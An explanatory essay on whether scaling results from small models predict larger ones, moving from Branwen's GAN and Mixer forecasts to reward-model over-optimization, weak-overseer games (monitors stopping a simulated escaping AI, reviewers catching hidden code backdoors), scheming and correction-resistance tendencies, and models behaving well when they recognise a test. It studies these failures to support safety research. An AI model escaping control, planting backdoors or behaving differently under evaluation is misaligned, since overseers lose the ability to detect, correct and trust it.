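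Another view is that the curves of serious architectures seldom cross, and that each design has a roughly fixed compute multiplier once training passes about 10²⁰ FLOP. The usual evidence is the scaling plot published with Mamba, a newer alternative to the Transformer. The compute needed to reach the same loss differs by at most a factor of about six across five architectures in the plot, and their curves rarely intersect. But researchers tend to include a design in such a plot only if it has already scaled reasonably well, so the plot provides little evidence about designs that dropped out earlier.

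### Branwen's record on GANs and MLP-Mixers

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while a second, trained against it, learns to distinguish them from real ones. GANs produced the most impressive synthetic images of 2018, but researchers soon moved to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, whose argument dates from 2022, Branwen says researchers dropped GANs without testing them fairly at scale.

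The usual complaint was that GANs are too unstable to train on large, varied datasets. Branwen points out that BigGAN, the leading design, became more stable when its developers trained it on 300 million images instead of about a million. He and several collaborators also trained GANs on a mixture of about 110 million images without the expected collapse. He asked other researchers for examples of large runs that failed and received none. He also could not find a scaling law for any GAN, and the only one he found for diffusion models was modest and described an outdated design.

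This is a good argument that the question was open. But Branwen calls the claim that diffusion models scale better "unproven, and false" at the top of the essay, then concedes further down that it may be true. Stable training lets a team build a large GAN, but it doesn't show how fast the images improve with compute. His own group's images were poor, which he blames on a software bug and too little training. He also had no scaling sweep for GANs, which is the evidence he expects for other methods.

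His prediction about MLP-Mixers has fared worse so far. In the 2023 argument he cited Tay and colleagues as evidence that Mixers scale about as well as Transformers. Their loss results support him, since the Mixer trailed the Transformer by 0.12 to 0.15 at all four sizes. But Tay and colleagues listed Mixers among the designs that are hard to scale, with a fitted slope of 0.32 against the Transformer's 0.54.

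The Mixer's results on language tasks were much worse. As model size increased from Small to XL, the plain Transformer's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.1 to 87.8, while the Mixer's fell from 65.4 to 57.3. Branwen noted that the experiment used Mixer layers only in the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input. That weakens both the case against Mixers and his own use of the loss figures.

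In 2022 Branwen wrote that the choice between attention, MLPs and convolutions "all washes out at scale". He says in a later note that Mixers have remained "distinctly inferior and not used in practice", though he still finds the idea plausible. The same year, he doubted that mixture-of-experts models were taking the right approach. He later counted this forecast as correct because current versions look so different from the early ones, which is generous given how well the general idea has done.

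### What would refute "it will win at larger scale"?

Branwen never said how much compute Mixers would need to win, so his forecast about them has not failed outright. A testable version would specify the baseline, the performance measure and the amount of compute at which Mixers would overtake the baseline.

Wen and colleagues predict that Muon will fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, a run of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the steady advantage that Qiu and colleagues found continues to that size, Muon should still be well ahead. One pair of carefully tuned runs at that size could show which prediction is wrong.

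Predicting a crossover also means predicting the results at intermediate scales. Suppose a new design needs 4 times a Transformer's compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its inventor says it will match the Transformer at 10²⁴. If both follow power laws with the same floor, this handicap must shrink by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, to about 2.8 at 10²¹ FLOP, 2.0 at 10²² and 1.4 at 10²³. A sweep that still finds a handicap near 4 at 10²² is strong evidence against the claim, obtained without the largest run. The inventor can still argue that the curve will bend later, but the measurements so far would not support that.

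### The argument over *Textbooks Are All You Need*

Phi-1, the Microsoft model that set off the 2023 argument, had 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on about 6 billion tokens of selected code and web text and 1 billion tokens of textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5, then on exercises. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, it beat models ten times its size that were trained on a hundred times as much data. Branwen's opponent concluded that data quality can matter more than data quantity or model size.

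Branwen replied that he had long considered most training data useless. In his view, training on everything works because nobody knows how to select the useful part, and a model that sees all the data at least misses nothing important. He therefore saw phi-1 as evidence for better data, not for complicated architectures. This is a fair answer, but if selection can replace so much data and so many parameters, a scaling curve describes a method together with its training data, and may change when the data does.

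Branwen also distrusted the benchmarks. He had already argued, about similar work, that small specialised models can match large ones on tests while lacking the broad, flexible knowledge that users want. He may well be right, but his claim is hard to refute unless he names a test that the small model should fail. A more concrete problem is that phi-1 depended on larger models. GPT-3.5 wrote some of its training text, and GPT-4 helped to select the rest. Epoch AI notes that the usual measure of training compute leaves out the compute used by the larger model.

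The benefit of selecting data may fade as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, finds that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. That supports Branwen's suspicion about selection, though not necessarily about synthetic text. However, Epoch AI thinks better data, including synthetic data, may explain most of the recent progress in training efficiency. The phi-1 result doesn't show which view is right, because the argument relied on one small model's score and neither side had a scaling curve for its data recipe.

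## What does this imply for testing alignment and safety techniques?

Branwen's advice is mostly about methods that make models more capable. He has said little about safety techniques, so applying the advice to them is an inference. His clearest statement on the subject is a forecast that scale would solve one safety problem.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a network fail. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted in 2022 that the largest image models would resist them without further papers on special defences. He based this on a theory that networks far larger than those of the time would be robust, and that smaller ones perhaps could not be.

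Branwen defended a similar view in a forum exchange about GANs. Another commenter compared GANs to language models trained to score well on a learned model of human ratings, where too much optimization makes the real ratings worse. Branwen replied that GPT-2 had much worse problems with adversarial examples and overfitting than GPT-3. The commenter said that making a model larger does not automatically make it robust. Branwen answered that nobody knew, because there was little scaling research on the question. He added that the long record of broken defences suggested small networks might be impossible to defend. The commenter objected that failures in small models are no evidence that size alone will protect large ones.

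That objection is sound. Branwen had a theory and some suggestive results but no scaling sweep, as with GANs. In 2025 he marked the forecast "not yet proven, line of research abandoned", and partly blamed a shift of attention to small models.

### What to plot

To follow Branwen's advice, a safety researcher would apply a technique and a plain baseline to models of several sizes, measure the same failure in each, and check whether the gap holds, closes or reverses. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give a convenient formula. If two error rates each follow a power law in compute F, their ratio does too:

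G(F) = γ·F^Δβ

Here γ is the ratio at the start and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. Held and colleagues mainly use the formula to compare one model's performance on different kinds of text, but it can also compare methods. They interpret Δβ only when a significance test shows that its sign is reliable.

As an invented example, suppose a safety technique halves the smallest model's failure rate, so γ is 0.5, and Δβ is 0.1. The technique leaves 63% of the baseline's failures with ten times the compute, 79% with a hundred times, and almost 100% with a thousand times. A test on only the smallest model would show that the technique prevents half of all failures.

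When testing safety techniques at different scales, a capability score may be a better horizontal axis than training compute, which is often the wrong choice. A failure such as hiding a flaw in code depends on what the model can do, and two models trained with equal compute can differ in ability because of their data or later training. When one model oversees another, the difference between their scores matters too.

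For attacks, the natural horizontal axis for a scaling curve is the attacker's effort. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger language models without safety training are only sometimes harder to attack, while attacks succeed steadily more often as the attacker uses more compute. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, helps, but if attacker and defender both double their compute, the attacker still gains. This advantage shrinks as models grow, and if the trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model could take more compute than defending it. That would be a weaker version of Branwen's forecast, because scale would make adversarial training work better but wouldn't replace it.

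*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that larger models take more compute to attack, but that their resistance does not improve to the same extent. In its results, the benefit of size varies with the type of attack.

Measuring effort can also reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. The UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a general bypass rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Developers had been strengthening their safeguards, so the improvement may not be due to scale.

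### Reward models and over-optimization

Researchers had already fitted curves to the problem raised in the GAN exchange. To train a language model on human feedback, developers often first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, so its score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

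Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest.

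Their horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the initial model. The gold score R starts at zero and follows these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the gain from optimization, and β measures how strongly over-optimization counteracts it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β·e^(α/β − 1).

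Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, while β fell as the reward model grew. Even a small fall in β matters because β is in the exponent. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best achievable gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. Larger reward models can therefore be optimized against further before the gold score peaks, and the fitted trend predicts how much further.

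Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula properly. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the prediction held. They also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance and did not follow the trend.

The same paper tests a safety technique at only one model size. Developers often add a penalty that discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Both the language model and the reward model had 1.2 billion parameters, so by Branwen's standard the result is weak evidence of how useful the penalty would be in larger systems.

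Another technique is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the language model changes. A member of the team raised this in the GAN exchange, noting that a GAN's second network trains constantly on new data, whereas the proxies in the experiments stayed fixed. If the coefficients remain the same from round to round, k rounds of retraining add βd·log k to the gold score. β is smaller for larger reward models, so the benefit at a given d should shrink with scale because there is less over-optimization to correct. A researcher who sees a technique's advantage narrow should therefore also check how often the baseline fails.

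Later work partly extends these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

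Gao and colleagues say the formulas may also fail once language models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not. They compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one over-optimized by about the same amount as the smaller, which is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few for a scaling curve.

### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

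Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put capability on the horizontal axis. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
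- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. A 400-point lead in Elo means the higher-rated model should win about 91% of the time. They also rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game. They then fitted lines to these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points above the overseer's.

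| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other three results, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In Wargames the slopes favour the overseer, but it starts so far behind that its estimated success is the lowest of the four, much like a method with a good exponent and a bad constant.

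Branwen's advice would help most with Backdoor Code. Reviewers start with an advantage, so a test on weak models would make code review look safe, but the opponent's skill rises faster as models get stronger. Engels and colleagues found that this happens because stronger models are more likely to write a backdoor that works, though their working backdoors are no harder to spot. That source of improvement should run out once nearly every backdoor works, so extending the straight line may exaggerate the danger from this kind of attack.

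The success rates were calculated from the fitted lines, on the assumption that neither side's skill levels off. The models were also only prompted to act as adversaries. A model that plays an escaping AI in a story may not be able to carry out the same plan, and a model trained to deceive might do much better than one following a prompt.

### Do risky tendencies grow with scale?

Held and colleagues looked for risky tendencies in models that had received no later safety training. They trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three datasets, and gave them questions from 154 sets that Anthropic developed to detect risky attitudes. They measured the average probability that a model assigned to the risky answer.

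Answers favouring self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence became more likely as compute grew, but answers suggesting scheming or resistance to correction mostly did not. For each tenfold increase in compute, the probability of answers resisting correction changed by −0.03, −0.29 or −0.39 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For scheming, the changes were 0.00, −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points.

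A single average over all these risks would have hidden the split. But the probabilities stayed within a few points of 50%, about what random yes-or-no answers would give. The models were also tiny by current standards, and agreeing with a statement is different from acting on it. The flat line for scheming is therefore weak evidence about models that can plan and use tools.

### Safety is a downstream measure

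Scaling laws work best for loss, which averages small errors over a huge amount of text. Safety scores are downstream measures, which are often much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

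The test set-up could also change the result. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner than those trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on a different held-out text. Another task gave a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in a second study that used a different number of answer choices. Safety tests vary at least as much in their prompts and scoring, so there is little reason to expect their curves to be smoother.

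Some of the irregularity comes from the scoring and can be reduced. Held and colleagues found that, with the usual multiple-choice format, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When they scored the full text of each answer as well as its letter, compute explained 61%, and accuracy barely fell.

Pass-or-fail scores can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an agent must avoid an unsafe action at each of 50 steps. If its error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, its chance of completing the whole task safely rises from 0.5% to about 60%. A researcher who records the error rate at each step is more likely to see the trend early.

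Rare failures are harder to measure. If a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 1%. Two techniques that both score zero in such a test could therefore have very different failure rates, and a curve fitted to those zeros would not show the difference.

### When models recognise the test

A safety curve can also improve because models get better at recognising tests. Suppose models of every size misbehave in 10% of real cases, but never when they recognise a test. If the recognition rate rises from 0% to 96% as the models grow, the measured failure rate falls from 10% to 0.4%. The curve would show a 25-fold improvement in safety, even though larger models behave no better in real use.

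The 96% in this example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not mean that the model behaved differently as a result. But at that rate, a good test score alone cannot distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well when it suspects a test. Comparisons between techniques have the same problem, because a technique might reduce the failure or merely teach the model to recognise when developers are testing for it. Researchers who plot failures against scale should also plot test recognition.

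A model's risk may also be low because its capabilities are limited, and that will change with scale. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's finding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the finding was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

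If current models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, their safety gives little assurance about their successors. A curve of harmful incidents could stay flat for several generations because no model could cause serious harm, then rise once one could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

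### What small experiments can still do

Much safety research does not need a scaling curve. One convincing example is enough to show that a failure can happen, however often it happens in larger models. The claim that a technique prevents the failure is broader, and needs evidence from models of more than one size.

Small experiments can also reveal a mechanism. Gao and colleagues asked whether random noise in the proxy's scores alone could explain over-optimization. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. It did fall, so something else had to be involved. They think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the model scores such answers unreliably. This suggests labelling the new answers as a remedy, which researchers can test at any size.

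Small experiments also let researchers try and discard many ideas quickly. Branwen's warning about small tests applies here too, because a team that drops every technique that fails in a small model may lose one that needs a more capable model. Debate, for example, needs a judge that can follow the arguments. Retesting a few of the more plausible failed techniques in a larger model would reduce that risk.

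A safety technique may also only need to work on the next generation of models, if developers can then use those models to help oversee the generation after. Engels and colleagues analyse this plan mathematically. Suppose a strong model's general rating is 400 points above its overseer's, but it is only as good at evading oversight as the overseer is at catching it. Direct oversight then succeeds half the time. Suppose also that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If developers first oversee a model halfway between the two and then use it as the next overseer, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and succeeds 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Three steps would give only 56%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. In games that strongly favour the model being overseen, a single step is best.

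The plan makes each extrapolation shorter, since a technique tested on today's models has to work only on slightly more advanced ones. But the risk of failure accumulates over generations. A technique with a 95% chance of success in each generation has only about a 60% chance of lasting through ten, even if the 95% never falls. Developers would therefore have to repeat the comparison with the baseline at every generation, before they trust the new model to oversee the next.
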